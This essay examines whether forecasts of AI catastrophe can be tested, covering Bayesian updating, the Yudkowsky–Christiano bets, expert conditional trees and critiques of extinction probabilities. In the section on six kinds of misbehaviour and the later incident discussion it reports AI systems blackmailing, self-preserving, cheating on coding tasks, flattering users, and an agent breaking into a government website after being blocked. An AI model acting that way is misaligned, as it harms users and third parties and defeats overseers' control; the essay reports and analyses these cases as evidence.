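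They want the forecast to follow from a theory supported by evidence, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand a demonstration with a real unfriendly superintelligence. They complain that the book relies on stories instead. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 to an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet have always maintained that new evidence fitted their views.

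Both sides have an interest in the answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they published the essay on its blog. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against building superintelligence. These interests give readers reason to check each side's claims about the evidence, but they don't make the arguments better or worse.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the behaviour of present AI systems counts against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is untestable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". This good behaviour is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicts such plots, in which case it is testable and has done badly. The most reasonable version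 of the complaint is that the theory makes predictions about present systems and that its supporters explain away the failures.

In a point-by-point reply to the essay, a forum user who posts as S.K. argues that we shouldn't expect AI models to plot openly yet, because no current model could take over or survive without people, and so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying.

### Hard to test does not mean false

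If a claim is untestable, its denial is too, so untestability cannot be evidence against both. For example, Julius Caesar either sneezed on the morning of his death or did not, and nobody will ever find out which. Untestability is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is very confident either way. The objection that a claim is untestable therefore has more force against Yudkowsky, who reportedly told a journalist that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, than against someone who puts the risk at 10%. It would have just as much force against someone who was 99.5% sure that AI was safe.

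Daniel Kokotajlo told Barnett that calling a theory untestable is shorthand for saying that it and a rival theory make the same predictions. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until it is too late to act, the optimists' theory is as untestable as the pessimists'. He would prefer critics to say that they find catastrophe implausible for other reasons, and that they don't expect any evidence to change their minds before it happens. He is also frustrated by how the debate has shifted. As he tells it, most people used to deny both that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone. As the first claim became harder to deny, they began to object that the second was untestable.

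Others deny that the two sides are in the same position. Suppose one person says that a volcano will erupt some day and another says that it never will. An eruption tomorrow would prove the second person wrong, but a quiet day would not prove either of them wrong. Kokotajlo replies to such examples that a quiet day is slight evidence against an eventual eruption, provided that the first person gave some chance to an eruption tomorrow. He is right, but the evidence is very weak if that chance was tiny. The AI case has a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record the event that would prove the optimists wrong.

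Claims that something is possible are especially hard to refute. In 2007 an essay on the blog of Yudkowsky's institute suggested that an AI could earn money over the internet, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. These claims have held up well, but the essay would not have been wrong if no AI had yet done any of these things. People who predicted only that something could happen therefore deserve less credit than those who said when it would happen or how likely it was.

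Kokotajlo thinks testability is more useful for judging people than for judging theories. In his view, good forecasters look for disagreements with others and bet on them, while fortune tellers avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong. He rates the institute above the average intellectual on this measure but below some other people who worry about AI, and he thinks he and Barnett both have more concrete records than Yudkowsky.

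Barnett does not call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo has made many detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo also thinks an outcome about as bad as extinction is more likely than not. A person can therefore expect catastrophe and still make forecasts that others can check, as Kokotajlo did in *AI 2027*.

### What a forecast of the end implies about the time before it

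Someone with a true theory of how AI leads to catastrophe should be able to predict some things along the way, though not everything critics might ask about. Similarly, an epidemiologist who expects a virus to infect millions of people within five months should have some estimate for the second month, but may not know how hard it will be to make a vaccine. It's reasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares how training shapes an AI's goals, but not to expect them to know OpenAI's revenue next year.

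Defenders of the institute reply that the warning signs may not appear before it is too late. Some threats are dangerous partly because they have no predictable early signs. Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right even if they can't say when superintelligence will arrive, because, as they argue, an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it.

An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry expects cars to cross it safely, so a thousand safe crossings by cars are no evidence against her claim. But she should be able to predict how far the bridge will bend under a ten-tonne van. If it bends only half as far as she calculated, she has reason to doubt her conclusion about the lorry.

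Yudkowsky and Soares do make a near-term prediction comparable to the bending of the bridge. They claim that training produces goals that only partly match what developers wanted, which should be true of weak systems as well as powerful ones. If so, today's models will sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users want, especially in situations unlike their training. This prediction is specific enough to be proven wrong, but many people who expect AI to go well would make it too.

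### How far an observation should change a belief

Suppose that a pessimistic theory gives some observation a 90% chance and a rival theory gives it 60%. Someone who starts with even odds between them and then makes the observation should give the pessimistic theory a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the observation fails to appear, the probability should fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

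Before looking, this person thinks the observation is 75% likely, halfway between 90% and 60%. Their expected belief after looking is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the same as their starting belief. The two are equal whatever the numbers, so nobody can expect evidence to strengthen a belief on balance. If an observation should make someone more confident, the opposite observation should make them less confident.

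Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't treat misbehaviour by today's models as support for their theory while dismissing good behaviour as irrelevant. By the same rule, critics who find friendly chatbots reassuring must accept that unfriendly ones would have been worrying.

The two changes can differ in size. In the example, the expected result raises the probability by ten points and the unexpected one lowers it by 30. A pessimist could honestly report small confirmations for years, as long as a single failed prediction would have lowered their confidence much more than each confirmation raised it. If the observation had been 90% likely under both theories, it would not have changed the probability.

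People can also become more confident without observing anything new, as a mathematician does on finding a proof. Some pessimists say their confidence has grown largely from examining other people's hopeful plans and repeatedly finding serious flaws. One of them predicted on this basis that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of how to make AI safe. This near-term prediction doesn't distinguish pessimists from optimists very well, because optimists who expect engineers to make AI safe by trial and error, as they did with cars and planes, would not expect such a theory either.

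### Six kinds of misbehaviour

In the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives":

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
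- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They argue that people should expect this if AI has alien drives, but not if it is easy to make AI nice.

Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence of human drives, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemitic.

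S.K. replies that some AI behaviour is alien. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online, and some Claude models had the same obsession. Grok posed as Hitler after xAI gave it an instruction, which was allegedly just not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Almost no human employee would respond to that instruction in this way.

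S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, because humans have committed genocide. Barnett and colleagues had argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI that is morally similar to them, and had noted that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence. S.K. thinks enhanced humans would be safer because they would keep most human instincts and none could destroy and rebuild civilisation alone.

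Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides compare the theory that AI has alien drives with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the theory that AI is easy to make nice, and Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory that AI has human drives. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in all three theories, and thinks that misbehaviour like this was 90% likely if AI has alien drives, 90% likely if it has human ones and 30% likely if it is easy to make nice. After seeing the list, they should give the first two theories 43% each and the third 14%. Their confidence in alien drives has risen by ten points, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say it should, but they still consider human drives equally likely. To favour alien drives over human ones, they would need more cases like the spirals and fewer like the cheating.

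Their own account of chatbots also weakens the list. They call friendly conversation poor evidence of a model's goals, because developers trained the model to imitate people and then to please customers. But training data from the internet also includes a great deal about blackmail and Nazis, so a model's cruelty may be imitation too.

Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspect. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is a fair warning against inventing hidden motives, but a less convincing reason to trust AI. People have long experience of colleagues, including ones who could have poisoned them and got away with it, but no experience of AI systems that could turn on them and get away with it.

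### What each side would have predicted

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare website after the site had blocked its research. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably have considered such an incident likely, because they expect capable agents to treat obstacles as problems to solve. But seven months earlier Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which an AI gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. An agent that ignores limits to finish its task is not very different from one that reward hacks.

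If, at a guess, the pessimists would have given such an incident a 90% chance and the critics 70%, its occurrence should move someone from even odds to 56% in the pessimists' favour. Without forecasts, both sides can say afterwards that they expected it.

Future incidents may not be much better evidence for choosing between the two views. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep fixing problems as they appear, and they say this is how language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky also thinks there is a decent chance that companies will control some problems, such as the delusions that chatbots cause, but he expects their fixes to hide the strangeness without removing it. Fewer incidents in 2027 would therefore fit both views. The critics would find it harder to explain a rising rate of incidents if developers had seriously tried to fix the problems.

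A more promising disagreement is about how well anyone can predict the results of training. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and they use evolution as their main comparison. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like the way a person learns, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably come to condemn it too. (S.K. points out that people raised to condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway.)

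Researchers could show forecasters a new model's training data and ask them to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations before anyone tests it. Accurate forecasts would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, and poor ones would count against their critics. If the results went against it, either side could still say that a superintelligence would be different, but it would have to explain why its account of training had failed on models people can examine.

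### The search for bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, tried to find near-term predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with AI having large effects on the economy well before it could endanger everyone. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to occasionally break the trends, and thought the world might end while most AI companies were still losing money. Both theories describe the years before a catastrophe, so the two researchers should have been able to find something to bet on.

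Christiano said he was happy to bet about almost anything. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested betting on a set of smooth-progress predictions at once. They could choose some performance measures, extrapolate each one's trend with model size, and bet on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. One trend might break by luck, but several breaks would be a real problem for Christiano's view.

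Yudkowsky agreed that the disagreement should show up in a portfolio of tests, but doubted that he and Christiano could settle the terms. He worried about how to define a break. He also expected most published trends to continue for at least the next period, because developers work to improve their scores on published tests. Above all, each man thought his own theory fitted the present world, so both would forecast much the same numbers from the same data.

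Yudkowsky named some events that would support Christiano, such as someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model, or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano's theory did not require these to happen soon, so Yudkowsky had no way to win a bet on them. Christiano also thought the world economy would probably double within some four-year period before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted it, but he could hardly collect on a bet against it until the world was about to end.

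Christiano was more specific about new ideas. He said it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation system the following year with a tenth of the computing power. He conceded that the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, had brought a gain of about that size and also counted against his view. But some of his economic predictions applied only once AI companies were making serious money. Yudkowsky called it "a bit of a shame" that Christiano's view could not be falsified yet. Barnett and colleagues later made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's view.

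Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky roughly guessed a 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the end was a long way off, and 40% if it was within about five years.

On these figures, a proof before such growth would favour Yudkowsky by less than two to one. The two men were also answering slightly different questions, and Christiano said such a proof would not surprise him much.

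### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

The clearest forecast from the exchange was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI won gold there by 2024. When another participant noted that the Metaculus forecast was 8% by 2025, he put his own probability at "at least 16%". Christiano had first said less than 4%, but he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals, as he explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

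Christiano's final estimates in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) were an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky kept his 16% for gold and gave no figure for the hardest problem.

AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The market resolved Yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. People had disagreed about some of the terms, including whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year. The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. He was therefore right about that problem, though no one had taken the opposite position.

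Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more credibility than he risked, but even he expected to lose the bet, since he put the chance that no AI would win gold at up to 84%.

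Christiano had said in advance how a gold medal would change his views, a clearer commitment than most people in this debate have made. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming abilities, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that the future was harder to predict than he had thought.

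He also warned against reading too much into the result. The question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Other participants noted that a program built for certain types of problem might win gold in a lucky year. Reaching odds of 32 to 1 would take five independent results of the same strength, all in Yudkowsky's favour. Even that would mainly show that Yudkowsky was better at forecasting AI's abilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophe.

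After the result, one reader said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could stake his reputation on a surprising claim, but they found no clear ones that would be settled before the end of the world.

### The events that would change people's minds

Researchers can also look for informative questions by asking people what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues did this in interviews of about an hour with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. Each interviewee then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change this estimate substantially, followed by later events that would change it further.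 The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram of how the probability of extinction changes depending on whether each event happens. The researchers also offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions, and ended up with 75 questions.

They measured a question's value by how much its answer should improve a person's forecast of extinction, using the logarithmic score. If p is the person's current probability of extinction and r is their probability after learning the answer, the expected improvement is

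D = r ln(r / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)).

The value of the question is the average of D over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues then divide this by the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that they should expect the question to remove.

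A forecaster like the one described earlier has a 5% estimate that would rise to 10% if a warning sign appeared (a 30% chance) and fall to about 2.9% if it did not. D is 0.0207 if the sign appears and 0.0057 if it does not, so the average is 0.3 × 0.0207 + 0.7 × 0.0057 = 0.0102. A perfect question would average 0.1985. Checking for the warning sign would therefore remove, on average, only about 5% of this person's uncertainty, even though the sign would double their estimate if it appeared.

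Eight superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely and 11 experts who were worried about it then rated a shortlist. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at about 17%.

| Event | Uncertainty removed for superforecasters | Uncertainty removed for experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money, the internet, or some housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
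| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, experts judge that viruses or other germs able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2030, experts or developers conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI was deceptive | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI that was seeking power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
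| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the world responds poorly | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Among the events that could happen by 2030, both groups expected to learn most from whether AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. The thresholds were quite high. For example, the event would count if AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts thought the event 37% likely and said it would nearly double their estimate of the risk.

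The superforecasters' high score came mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Learning the answer would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, but only about 0.5% on average for the other seven. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

The method still improved on the usual way of choosing questions. For events up to 2030, the superforecasters found the new questions nine times as informative on average as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). One popular question was whether AI would pass a well-known version of the Turing test, and the answer would hardly change anyone's view of how likely extinction is.

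The worried experts expected to learn much less from events by 2030 than from later ones. They expected that learning the answer to an average question about 2030 would remove 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070 (p = 0.043). This supports the critics' complaint that the pessimists' theories have few strong implications for the near term. But the sceptical superforecasters also expected to learn little by 2030, with an average of 1.2%, which supports Kokotajlo's point that both sides have this problem.

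People may not change their minds in the way they expect. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their risk estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the events on the shortlist had a deadline before 2030, so these two forecasters may have been responding to other news or to the exercise itself.

In the later survey, seven superforecasters considered combinations of four events: AI shutting people out of ordinary life, germs that could cause extinction becoming feasible, developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, and AI killing over a million people. The group's average estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from 0.94% to about 0.3% if none of these happened, and rise to about 10% if all four did. That is still lower than the 17% the worried experts gave before any of the events had occurred.

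## Pessimism as a probability, a bias and a rule for acting

Someone who calls the worried experts in the conditional-tree study pessimists might mean that their 17% estimate is a high probability, that it is higher than the evidence supports, or that they give forecasts of bad outcomes extra weight when deciding what to do.

A person can be a pessimist in any one of these senses without the others. Suppose Anna's town floods in six years out of ten, while Ben's and Carla's towns flood in one year out of a hundred. Anna gives a flood next year a 60% chance, which is high but matches the record, and she pays for defences only if they cost less than the damage she expects them to prevent. Ben decides the same way, but he gives a flood a 5% chance, which is low but still five times the recorded rate. Carla correctly says 1%, but she plans as though the flood were certain, whatever the defences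 cost.

Flood records can show that Anna is right and Ben is wrong, but not whether Carla is wrong, because she accepts the records and disagrees with others only about how to act.

### Whether extinction can have a useful probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here.

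The forecaster could count similar past events, as car insurers do. People have tried this for AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. There are too few to establish a trend, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, and the trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

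The forecaster could also calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

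That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the participants' written reasons that the participants were speculating much as anyone else would.

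They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, since being good at predicting elections wouldn't make someone's forecast of an alien landing believable. They also argue that scoring forecasts can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

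These figures are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck strongly affects the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks, given enough independent questions about rare events. But nobody has 1,000 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI, so the objection still holds for that forecast.

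Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a guess isn't good enough. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would certainly hurt the people who would have used them. Officials may also misread probability estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she gave AI doom only a 15% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

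The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case by comparing these estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the parish registers would have shown his mistake, but no record could show that someone is wrong to put the chance of extinction from AI at 30%.

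### Acting without a stated probability

Alexander defends such numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between possible outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. A person should give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for one they suspect is biased in an unknown direction. They know much more about the fair coin, but they can say so separately. Without numbers, they have to use words such as "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%.

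This is a good defence of stating one's opinion as a number, but it doesn't show that anyone should rely on the number. The Cosmos Institute objects that people treat these figures as rough impressions when critics challenge them, but as serious estimates when they calculate how to spend money.

A more practical reply is that governments act on a probability whether or not they state one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. If a government that cares only about expected costs declines to pay, it is acting as though the chance of the disaster were below 1%. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain of safety.

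However, the government's choice shows at most whether it is acting as if the probability is above or below 1%. It may have declined because it doubted that the precaution would work or thought it had no right to impose it. If a precaution is worth taking at both 0.38% and 3%, officials can take it without deciding whether the superforecasters or the experts are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a later version of their argument published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, and expect all of these to help however AI develops. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

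The remaining disagreement is mainly about policies that limit who can have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies could make catastrophe more likely, because a weakness in one model would affect every product built on it, and because only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay reasonably asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of this if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable. They can still argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, but that is a claim about political fairness, not the size of the risk.

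*AI as Normal Technology* also separates "speculative" risks, which research might show to be zero, from risks such as nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. Its example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war depend on judgement too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter at 40% or more. The asteroid is also a poor example of a risk to set aside, since astronomers learned it was harmless by taking the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring.

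In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. He imagines a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one side has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

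Lohn then shows how a sceptic and a worried expert could give probabilities 250 times apart, as two groups did in an earlier study, while agreeing about the evidence for catastrophe:

| | Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The implied probability is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the sum of the two certainties. Lohn invented the figures to illustrate what the groups might have meant. He recommends that officials ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. His example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If the worried expert's certainty of no catastrophe fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, the implied probability of catastrophe would double to 50%, although the expert would have learned almost nothing.

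### The record of failed prophecies

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier prophecies of doom failed. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return in the 1840s, and many of them settled on 22 October 1844. In 1910 people feared that poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's comet would kill everyone when the Earth passed through it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer.

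The strength of this argument depends on which warnings are counted. Miller took his date from the Bible, and most astronomers in 1910 said that the comet's tail was too thin to hurt anyone. No prediction of the end of the world has come true, but several warnings from specialists about dangers they had studied have. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that its misuse would produce resistant bacteria. In January 1986 engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger because cold weather could stop its seals from working. The shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven people on board.

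The AI Futures Project uses COVID-19 as an example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project accepts that other warnings, such as the comet scare, were false alarms, and claims only that people should judge a warning on the evidence instead of dismissing it because it is uncertain.

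A list of famous warnings that came true is as biased as a list of famous failures. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner took a more systematic approach in a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four really were false alarms. The others included real dangers and cases that scientists had not settled. This is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but it doesn't show how often warnings come true, because the study covered only warnings that critics had already called false alarms. A fair estimate would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, and it would have to allow for warnings that led people to prevent the harm.

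Even a long run of failed prophecies would not reduce the probability that the next one comes true to zero. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an event that has not happened in n cases a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next. After 200 failed prophecies, the next would have about a 0.5% chance of coming true. The rule treats all prophecies as equally credible, so the figure should be adjusted for how well supported a particular warning is.

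Anyone who looks back at past predictions of extinction will find that they all failed, however dangerous the past was, because only survivors can look back. Suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 50% risk of extinction and another 1,000 each faced a 1% risk. On average, 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones would survive, and historians on all 1,490 would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong.

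Philosophers disagree about whether survival is itself evidence of safety. A historian who did not know which kind of planet they lived on could reason that 66% of the survivors live on the safer kind (990 out of 1,490). Some philosophers object that nobody could have observed anything except survival, so observing it should not change anyone's mind. Even if the historian is right, survival favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

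Disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem. If new technologies had repeatedly killed a tenth of humanity, survivors would have recorded it, but no technology has ever killed that many people. That history is a legitimate reason to start with a low probability of such a disaster from AI. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could act on its own, because no earlier technology could.

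### Measuring and correcting pessimism

If enough forecasts have resolved, researchers can measure a tendency to overestimate the probability of bad outcomes. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, asks experts for the probabilities of events such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared forecasts from four of the group's surveys with what happened. The experts gave 69 clearly bad events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred.

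Specialists in American politics overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points but were still the most accurate group. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time.

The size of the error varied with the forecast, so Little did not simply subtract 23 points from each one. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than 50%, only one happened. Of the 16 above 75%, 13 happened. About 15 of the 69 events happened in total, so only about one of the 13 in between did. Little therefore fitted a smooth curve that converts the experts' median forecast into the chance that the event happens, and he uses it to correct new forecasts. The curve lowers a forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, but hardly changes very high forecasts.

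Individual experts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20. Taking the median improved this to 0.17, and correcting the median improved it to 0.10. Someone who knew that 22% of the events would happen, and forecast 22% for every event, would have scored 0.17, the same as the uncorrected median. The corrected median's better score shows that the experts could clearly tell likely events from unlikely ones, and that their main weakness was the general level of their forecasts.

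Little's score for the curve appears to come from the same events he used to fit it, which makes the curve look more accurate than it would be on new ones. The curve did well in one early test. The experts gave a 50% chance that the Senate's parliamentarian would lose her job by the end of June 2025. The curve reduced this to 14%, and she kept the job.

The 69 events were also not all independent, so they are weaker evidence than 69 independent events would be. In October 2024 the experts gave bad events an average probability of 44%, and 11% happened. Some of those questions concerned disputes over the coming election, and Donald Trump's victory may have made several disputes unlikely at once. Little also could not test whether the experts overestimated the probability of bad events more than that of good ones, because Bright Line Watch had asked about too few good or neutral events. The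 experts may overestimate how likely events are in general, whether good or bad. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would have been good news.

In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch's researchers are cautious about extending the correction. In July 2026 they applied it to experts' forecasts of whether certain attacks on democracy would take place. They also asked the experts how likely each attack was to succeed if it did take place. On average, the experts gave losing candidates who refused to concede a 27% chance of blocking the winner. The researchers suspected that this was too high but did not correct it, because they had no earlier forecasts of that kind to compare it with.

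If the correction can't be transferred between two kinds of forecast by the same experts about the same country, there is little reason to transfer it to AI. Applying the political curve anyway would cut the 62% chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave to AI causing a major harm event by 2050 to somewhere between 14% and 41%. The curve is much less useful for forecasts of extinction. Among individual forecasts below 10%, the average was 5% and about 3% of the events happened, but 69 events are too few to show whether a forecast of 1% should be 0.01%.

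The direction of the bias may differ too. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020) found that forecasts of inflation and economic growth swing between optimism and pessimism, so a correction fitted to one period could make forecasts worse in the next. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities, while the few forecasts of harm that have resolved mostly overestimated the harm. A correction for AI would need dozens of resolved forecasts of damage, from the same people and on questions chosen in advance. It might then improve forecasts of thefts and accidents, but it would be of almost no use for forecasts of extinction.

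### Motives on both sides

Without such a record, people often look for bias in forecasters' motives. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several reasons estimates of extinction risk might be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In AI safety circles, a high estimate can show commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also belong to communities that worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think that those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. That may be fair in a policy debate, but a one-sided list can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

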